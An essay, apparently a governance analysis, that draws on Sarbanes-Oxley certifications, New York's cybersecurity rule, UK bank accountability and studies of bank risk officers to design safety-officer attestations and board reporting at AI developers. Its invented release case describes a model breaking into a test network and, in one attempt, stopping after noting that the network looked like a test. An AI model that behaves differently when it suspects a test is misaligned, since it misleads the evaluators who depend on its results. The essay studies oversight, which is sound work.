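Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executives of both companies denied knowing about the frauds. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. Under the U.S. Code (2010), they certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated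 them. The statute requires that evaluation within the 90 days before the report, but since 2003 the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have set it at the end of the reporting period.

The signers must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers, "whether or not material". An executive who hides such a problem from the committee has to sign a false statement every quarter. A developer could copy this by having its safety officer certify that the safety committee has received every result above an agreed level.

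Section 906, a criminal provision in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires the same two executives to certify that the report complies fully with the law and "fairly presents" the company's condition. The certification is not limited to what the executives know, but a false one is a crime only if the executive knows that the report falls short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

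Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. According to Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), the SEC can use an inaccurate certificate as evidence that someone is unfit to be a company officer, which may lead to a ban. Signing also makes it difficult for the two executives to claim later that they did not know what was in the report.

### Whether certification changed anything

The best natural experiment on certification began in June 2002, a month before the act, when the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), compared companies that certified with those that did not. They found no unusual movement in share prices or trading for either group, possibly because investors already knew which accounts to distrust.

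In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a different answer for the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order. Their shares rose abnormally when they certified their statements, and rose more for banks that outsiders found hard to assess. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since a signature adds the most information when readers have little ability to check the statements themselves. That would favour attestations at AI developers, whose tests outsiders can hardly check.

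Lobo and Zhou (2006) compared the same companies' accounts before and after certification began. Afterwards, managers made fewer accounting adjustments that raised profits and were quicker to report losses than gains. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) followed more than 8,000 companies from 1987 to 2005 and also found less manipulation through accounting adjustments after 2002, but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target. In the same way, an AI developer could scrupulously report the tests covered by the attestation and run fewer tests of anything else.

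Certification probably contributed to the more cautious accounting, but none of these studies of accounts can isolate its effect. The same act also created a new regulator for auditors and required reviews of internal controls, and managers had just watched Enron's executives face prosecution.

### New York's cybersecurity rule

New York's rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies is the closest match to a safety officer's job because it requires a technical specialist's signature. By 15 April each year, a company must tell the state's Department of Financial Services whether it complied with the rule during the previous calendar year. Under the 2023 revision, the chief information security officer and the highest-ranking executive must both sign this statement, according to JD Supra.

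They can sign one of two forms, either certifying "material" compliance or admitting non-compliance. Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* (2026) lists what the second form must contain: each section of the rule that the company failed to meet, the nature and extent of the failure, and either a timetable for fixing it or confirmation that the company has done so. The second form is a good idea because a person whose only options are a clean certificate and no certificate will be under pressure to sign the clean one.

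Signers must base the certificate on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance, according to the requirement quoted by Paul Hastings, and companies must keep those records for five years. Making a false statement to the department is itself a violation, and Cooley warns that the signer could be personally liable. Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs* describes a company that paid $2 million for several violations. It had certified compliance four years in a row despite failings that included an email system without multi-factor authentication, an extra check on a user's identity.

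The annual certificate goes to the state, while the security officer's yearly written report goes to the board. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Cybersecurity governance* (2017), as amended in 2023, also requires a "timely" report on material problems, but this may go to senior executives instead of the board, so the directors could be the last to get urgent news. A developer that borrows the rule should require that these reports go to the board as well.

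### Personal responsibility in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, relies less on periodic signatures. Each senior manager at a bank has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager. To do so, they must show under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position "could reasonably be expected to take". In 2013, Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

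One British case involved an attestation very similar to one a safety officer might write. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system built by SABIS, a company in the same group. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, gave the board an attestation dated 17 April, the day before the decision to go ahead. Its one paragraph on the supplier's readiness ended with "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

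The confirmation was a letter SABIS had written 12 days earlier. Some tests were still unfinished, and SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" they would raise no concerns. SABIS was relying on letters from subcontractors, one of which had not yet replied. Most of these letters listed unfinished tasks. Abarca, who had once run SABIS's Spanish company, did not ask SABIS for an updated letter, and the board's papers did not include the original.

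The new system failed almost at once. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. The regulator fined Abarca £81,620, after a discount for settling, but made no finding of dishonesty. Linklaters notes that this was the first enforcement of the conduct rules for senior managers.

Several people had signed true statements about their own expectations. The subcontractors expected to be ready, SABIS expected no trouble, and Abarca was satisfied with SABIS. By the time these statements reached the board, they looked like facts about the computer system. If the board had required the sentence "SABIS finished the following tests on the following dates", somebody would have had to check which tests SABIS had finished and when.

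| Model | Who signs | Wording | Standard of knowledge | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, quarterly | No materially untrue or misleading statement; controls evaluated | "Based on the officer's knowledge" | SEC action, including a ban from serving as an officer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The same two | Report complies with the law and "fairly presents" the company's condition | Crime requires knowledge that the report falls short | $1 million and 10 years; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
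| New York cybersecurity rule | Security officer and highest-ranking executive, yearly | Material compliance, or an admission of non-compliance | Documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance | Fines for the company; possible personal liability |
| UK senior managers regime | Statement of responsibilities for each senior manager | Which areas the manager answers for | Reasonable steps | Fine or ban; prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |

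### Whether a signature helps

People probably check a document more carefully when they have to sign it. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, had been inflating its profits for years when the certification rules took effect. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he had balked at certifying the false accounts in 2002, but he signed in the end. In 2003 he went to the authorities.

The psychological evidence that signing makes people more honest is weaker than it once seemed. Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers could not reproduce the effect with 1,235 participants, and the journal retracted the original paper a year later after other scientists found signs of fabricated data in one experiment. The research tested where people sign, not whether they sign, but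 a board should not expect much from a signature alone. An attestation is useful because it requires the officer to ask for the log before signing.

Signing also makes the signer responsible, at least in principle, but a certificate does not prove what the signer knew. Prosecutors charged HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, under the new certification law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

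Signing becomes routine when it is frequent. When the British government consulted on reforming its regime, firms said that yearly certificates for staff below the senior managers meant thousands of assessments, and several called the certificate a formality. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove from the statute both those certificates and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities, so that regulators could set their own requirements. The first changes to the regulators' own rules mostly took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), and HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government has put the legal changes into a bill. The complaints came largely from firms that bear the cost, and a small minority of respondents defended the certificates.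 Still, the government seems right to keep personal responsibility at the top while cutting the paperwork below. A safety officer should likewise sign for major releases but not for weekly test summaries.

A certification requirement also produces more signatures lower down, because an executive who must certify something naturally asks subordinates to certify their parts first. Carter Ledyard points out that section 302 does not apply to the people who sign these sub-certifications. According to an earlier JD Supra article, New York's original form had signers attest that they had reviewed other people's "certifications and opinions". If an attestation depends on six junior signatures, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 74%. The officer should personally check a sample of the underlying records and name any claim they are taking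 on trust.

Lawyers will want defensive wording such as "Nothing has come to my attention", which protects an officer who never looked. The remedy is to agree on a fixed form, with blanks that require numbers and dates, before anyone knows the results. Any qualification an officer adds will then be visible.

The most serious objection is that the officer may take the blame for someone else's decision. In 2023, after the SolarWinds hack, the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Its complaint cited sub-certifications that Brown had signed and executives had relied on. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, but by then Brown had spent two years as a defendant.

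A developer can reduce this danger by having the officer sign for the facts and their own judgement, and having whoever approves the release sign for that decision. The chief executive should also sign a statement that nobody has withheld results from the officer. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly protects auditors by prohibiting a company's officers and directors from misleading them. The company should pay for the officer's legal defence and treat an honest error in an estimate differently from a concealed result. An officer who can neither see the logs nor reach the directors should not sign.

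### A draft for the invented release

The officer in the invented case could sign the following page a week before the planned release and send it to the chair of the safety committee. The page uses the detailed results, in which the model had one hour for each of 25 attempts and four hours for each of the other 25.

> I, the safety officer, signed this attestation at 18:00 on 3 May, ahead of the release planned for 10 May. It covers only the network break-in test of model version 7.2, offered through our own servers with current safeguards, and does not cover other dangers, other versions or publication of the model's weights. The testers followed the plan the committee approved on 12 April, except that five of the four-hour attempts crashed and have not been rerun. I compared the attached table with the automatic log myself, and it lists all 50 attempts logged when I signed, including 4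 successes and 5 crashes. No attempt lasted longer than four hours or used a professional attacker's tools. In 7 failures the model had an administrator's password when time ran out, and in another it wrote that the network looked like a test and stopped. I put the chance that someone uses this version in a break-in causing more than $10 million of damage within 90 days of release below 5%, and I attach my reasoning and past forecasts; one tester puts the chance at 15%. I consider 4 successes in 20 completed four-hour attempts "reliable" enough to require the stronger safeguards, and I advise against release on 10 May. The chief executive disagrees and has attached a reply, but has countersigned to confirm having withheld no result from me and asked nobody to change one. This attestation lapses on 2 June, or earlier if anyone changes the model or its safeguards, completes another attempt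 or finds one missing from the table. I will tell the chair the same day, and nobody may rely on the attestation again until I have struck out whatever is no longer true and signed it again.

The officer signs this page but still opposes the release, because a risk just under 5% can be too high when two months' work would reduce it. The 5% is the least certain number on the page. Four successes on a simulated network are weak evidence of how many criminals will try the model, so the officer has to estimate that from monitoring records and earlier releases. The tester's 15% shows the directors how much informed people disagree.

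The page includes no claim that the model is safe. The word "reliably" appears only in the dissent, because the officer and the chief executive agree on the results but disagree about what the framework means.

### After a late adverse result

On 8 May the testers rerun the five crashed attempts, and the model breaks in on three of them. It has now succeeded in 7 of 25 completed four-hour attempts, or 28%, up from 20%. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about an 81% chance of getting in at least once, up from 67%. The page lapses, and the officer marks it up by hand.

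| Clause | What the officer does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Keeps it | The model and its safeguards are the same |
| 2. Procedure | Strikes out the exception | The testers have now rerun the crashed attempts |
| 3. Completeness | Strikes it out | The log has 55 attempts and the table has 50 |
| 4. Judgement | Strikes it out | The estimate relied on the earlier results |
| 5. Known gaps | Keeps it, after checking the new transcripts | None of the old gaps has closed |
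| 6. Dissent | Strikes out "4 successes in 20" and the tester's figure | The count has changed, and the tester and the chief executive may have changed their minds |
| 7. Lapse | Keeps it, with a new expiry date | The officer will need it again |

The officer can sign new versions of clauses 2 and 3 that evening, with a table of 55 rows. Clause 4 may take longer because the officer has to reassess the risk of real damage using the new evidence, even if the chief executive argues, perhaps correctly, that five extra attempts hardly change that risk. If the officer has no figure that seems honest by 10 May, the clause should stay blank.

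The company needs to decide beforehand what to do if clause 4 is blank on the morning of a release. A sensible rule is to hold the release until the committee chair has spoken to the officer and either allowed it or stopped it in writing. Without such a rule, everyone has a reason to leave the 3 May page in the file, because it still shows a risk below 5% and is signed by the officer.

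## Whether direct reporting has worked in banks

No AI developer has run a direct reporting line openly enough, or for long enough, to show whether it makes models safer. Banks provide the best substitute evidence, because many appointed chief risk officers in the 1990s and 2000s and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 then tested those officers severely. But only one of the main studies compared banks by who their risk officer reported to.

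### Seven banks with a direct line

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined how 85 mostly large American banks managed risk in 2006 and tracked their shares from July 2007 to December 2008. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of the banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had another arrangement or no chief risk officer.

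An investment of $100 in the average bank of the 85 shrank to about $74 in those 18 months. Allowing for differences in size, capital, lending and governance, the basic estimate implies about $98 if the bank's risk officer reported to the board and $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, which measures profit against shareholders' money, followed the same pattern.

A direct reporting line alone is unlikely to have doubled what shareholders kept. The group has only seven banks, so the advantage of reporting to the board could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 41 percentage points, and one or two unusual banks could account for much of it. The sample also leaves out investment banks such as Lehman Brothers.

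Some of the other results weaken the case for putting more trust in boards. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, did no better in the crisis, and in some analyses did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that directors had pushed for profitable risks that later went wrong. Having the risk officer among the top executives made no clear difference either. Banks with a board risk committee did better than those without one only if the committee met more than about six times a year, and the average committee met four times.

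### A stronger risk function

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It scored each company every year on six measures, none of which covered the reporting line: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

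Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. A clearly stronger risk function (one standard deviation higher on the index) was associated with a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% the next year, depending on the method. That improvement is modest and much easier to believe than the gap between $98 and $46. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

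Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into two parts, one for the experience and activity of the board's committee and one for the risk officer's relative pay. The committee part better explained the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis. Over the longer period, when they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the full index had a clear effect but neither part did on its own. An important risk officer and an attentive committee may need each other to be effective.

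### Why cause is hard to establish

Cautious banks may choose both direct reporting lines and safer investments. Suppose there are 100 cautious banks, which each lose 20% of their value in a crisis, and 100 bold ones, which each lose 50%. Suppose also that direct lines have no effect on losses, but 60 of the cautious banks have one and only 20 of the bold ones do. The banks with direct lines then lose 27.5% on average and the others lose 40%. A researcher who could not see which banks were cautious would wrongly conclude that direct lines reduced losses by 12.5 percentage points.

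The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a powerful risk officer, just as people in flood zones buy more flood insurance. A simple comparison would then make good risk officers look useless or harmful.

Aebi and colleagues used arrangements from before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused them, but they say that they had no valid way to rule out a hidden common cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its losses and its risk function. The benefit of a stronger risk function remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. It also remained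 when they predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size. But a bank that becomes more cautious may hire a stronger risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, and they consider it very difficult to separate that from a real effect of the officer.

### Risk officers and derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reported a less favorable result from 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays.

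The study offers two explanations. The first is that risk officers wanted influence and could gain more of it by promising higher profits for a given amount of risk than by saying no. In the American Sociological Association's account of the study, Pernell describes officers who "rebranded themselves" and shrank the safety margins that banks had kept below their limits. The second is that the appointment may have made other managers less careful. According to a University of Toronto article on the study, creating a senior post for risk signalled to everyone else that somebody was already dealing with it.

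Banks can use derivatives to reduce risk as well as to take it, so a bank that trades more of them isn't necessarily taking more risk. Some banks may also have hired a risk officer because they already planned to trade derivatives. But the two ways a risk officer might increase a bank's risk could easily apply to AI companies. A safety officer who wants to stay involved in decisions may start finding ways to release each model, and engineers may test less thoroughly because safety is the officer's job.

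### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it gave researchers a cleaner test because they left banks less choice about how to oversee risk. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make changes with banks that already complied.

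The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), found no evidence that either the committee or the officer changed how much risk banks took. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports the results of 120 analyses. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction at the usual significance threshold. Because the analyses overlap so much, the 14% is weaker evidence of increased risk than it seems.

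This is weaker evidence against direct reporting than it appears. In the 2019 version, only four of the 23 banks above the higher threshold lacked a risk officer when the law passed, so the test of risk officers rested on those four. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also could not tell whether an officer really reported to the committee. The study does suggest that a legal duty to fill the post has little effect by itself.

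Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, likewise found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to create a committee. Banks that had already created one voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days, though their shares were more volatile overall. Among these volunteers, banks whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer impaired assets and better risk-adjusted returns. Again, the banks that volunteered may have differed from the others in ways that explain these results.

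In 2017 the same team interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. All 18 who answered the question said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, and no chair described a chief executive obstructing that contact. The chairs rated how often their committees disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The low rating could mean that managers brought sensible proposals or that directors seldom pushed back, and the chairs were judging their own committees. The committees also spent about half of their meeting time on regulators' requirements, and Stulz and colleagues conclude that this work limits how much they can monitor.

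Directors' actions before a warning arrives may matter too. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, links better performance to boards that adopted risk appetite practices, which set out how much risk the company will accept. However, the link may exist because well-run banks are the ones that adopt these practices.

| Study | Banks and years | What it compared | Result |
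|---|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | 85 banks, 2007–2008 | Whom the risk officer reported to | Much smaller losses with a line to the board |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Strength of the risk function | Lower tail risk |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had appointed a risk officer | More complex derivatives |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues, final version | Banks above $3 billion, 2005–2018 | Banks that the law forced to change, and others | No clear effect on risk |
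| Stulz and colleagues | Banks above $10 billion, 2003–2018 | Voluntary and forced risk committees | Lower tail risk only for volunteers |

### Where the warnings went in four failures

Statistics cannot show what happened to a particular warning, but official inquiries sometimes can.

HBOS, a British bank, needed a state rescue in 2008. Its former head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had advised the board to slow down because the bank's sales culture had outgrown its controls. He said the finance director had kept this warning from being properly minuted. HBOS dismissed Moore in 2004. The accounting firm KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated his complaints for the bank and did not support them.

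However, Moore's warning was mainly about selling to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), put those losses at £25 billion, a fifth of the corporate loan book. It found that successive heads of group risk lacked experience in the field, had less status than the heads of the lending divisions, and knew their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. The risk department was therefore unlikely to give a clear warning about the corporate loans.

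Lehman Brothers' directors heard about a complaint but missed its most important part. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior finance employee, wrote to several executives, including the chief risk officer, about accounting problems. The audit committee learned of the letter and asked for a full investigation. In June, Lee told the outside auditors, Ernst & Young, about Repo 105 transactions, in which Lehman swapped securities for cash at the end of a quarter, recorded the swap as a sale and bought the securities back days later. These transactions had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of May. Lehman collapsed in September. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that the auditors met the audit committee the day after talking to Lee and did not mention Repo 105. Ernst & Young maintained that its work met professional standards.

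A direct line from the risk officer might not have helped, because Lee worked in the finance department and had to rely on others to pass on what he knew. Giving the committee the right to question him in person probably would have helped.

The board of MF Global, an American futures broker, raised the limits on the company's large bets on the bonds of indebted European governments despite warnings from its chief risk officer, Michael Roseman. Roseman told Congress in 2012 that he had raised the danger in 2010 with the board and with Jon Corzine, the chief executive, who had made the bets. He said his main concern was that the company would run out of cash if lenders demanded more collateral, and that others had called his scenarios implausible. Roseman left early in 2011, the bets grew to more than $6 billion, and the company went bankrupt that October as its cash ran out.

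Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although it was roughly twice the size at which the Federal Reserve requires one who reports to the board. The bank held long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Its model showed that the risk exceeded the bank's limits, and in April 2022 managers changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which made the risk look smaller. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), managers' updates to directors did not properly highlight the bank's cash problems until November. The following March, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

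Sending the risk officer's reports to the board unedited might have made a difference at Silicon Valley Bank, provided someone was in the post to write them. It would have changed nothing at MF Global, because the directors already knew about the risks. These four cases cannot show how often direct warnings succeed, because nobody commissions an inquiry into a bank that acted on its risk officer's warnings and avoided trouble.

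### What bank risk officers have that safety officers lack

Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, so when a chief executive overrules a risk officer, both the chief executive and the directors know that an examiner may read the officer's memo. AI developers are only partly subject to this kind of scrutiny. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and test models itself, while California receives summaries that the company writes. No American agency appears to examine AI developers routinely, as bank examiners do with banks. Supervision has limits even in banking. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its own staff had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

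Banks also calculate their capital ratios by common rules, so a director can compare one bank's ratio with another's. Each bank estimates value at risk with its own model, but supervisors judge those models by the same Basel backtest. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds. METR's time horizons come closest to a shared measure, but they are a very indirect measure of how much harm a model could do. A common test does not stop a bank from adjusting its own assumptions, as JPMorgan did before its "London Whale" losses, but it gives outsiders a way to spot a risk model that is too optimistic.

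The third advantage risk officers have is that they belong to a profession. The Global Association of Risk Professionals has held examinations for risk managers since 1997, and a risk officer who resigns on principle can apply to thousands of other American banks. AI safety officers have no comparable qualification, no body that could support or discipline them, and perhaps a dozen possible employers. Professional standards would help them resist pressure, though Pernell, Jung and Dobbin show that bad ideas can also spread through a profession. If safety officers come to see their job as maximising capability for a given amount of risk, common training will teach all of them to work close to the risk limit.

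Bankers can learn of some mistakes from their losses while there is still time to act. In December 2006, Goldman Sachs's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row, Joe Nocera reported in *Risk Mismanagement* (The New York Times, 2009). David Viniar, the finance chief, called a meeting, and the bank began to reduce its exposure months before the market collapsed. Executives had learned of the problem from the daily figures, so no risk officer needed to warn the board. An AI developer can go just as long without noticing harm from its systems if the harm happens on someone else's computers.

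The bank studies judge risk officers mainly by share prices and bad loans, which reflect losses to the bank. The worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on outsiders, so a developer's shares might do very well while its safety officer was failing. This limits what a future study of safety officers could show, and a sample of a dozen companies would be far too small for the comparison in any case.

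### Two conclusions from the same gap

AI developers arguably need direct reporting more than banks do, because they lack much of what supports a bank's risk officer. A bank's directors might learn of a dangerous position from an examiner, an auditor or the daily losses, but at a developer, the safety officer may be the only person who both understands the problem and has a reason to tell the board.

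One can also argue that a direct reporting line will achieve less for AI safety officers. Roseman had access to MF Global's directors, but nobody outside the company had to see his warning or ask how the directors had responded. He failed to persuade them and then lost his job. A safety officer whose estimate rests on 4 break-ins in 50 attempts has weaker evidence than Roseman did, and directors can dismiss it just as easily.

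One of the two arguments concerns whether directors hear about a problem, and the other concerns whether they act on it once they do. Suppose that without a direct line, a bank's directors would learn of a serious danger 60% of the time and a developer's directors only 10%, and that a direct line raises both to 90%. Suppose also that the bank's directors act on 70% of what they learn, partly because a supervisor is watching, while the developer's act on 30%. For every 100 dangers, the bank's directors would then act on 21 more with a direct line (30 × 0.7), and the developer's would act on 24 more (80 × 0.3).

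These percentages are invented, and different ones could favour either side. But if the developer's directors also acted on 70%, the same reporting line would lead to action on 56 more dangers instead of 24. The most promising way to raise the developer's figure is probably to have an outside auditor or regulator read the officer's report and the board's written answer, because directors who expect an outsider to read their answer will find it harder to dismiss a danger without a reason.
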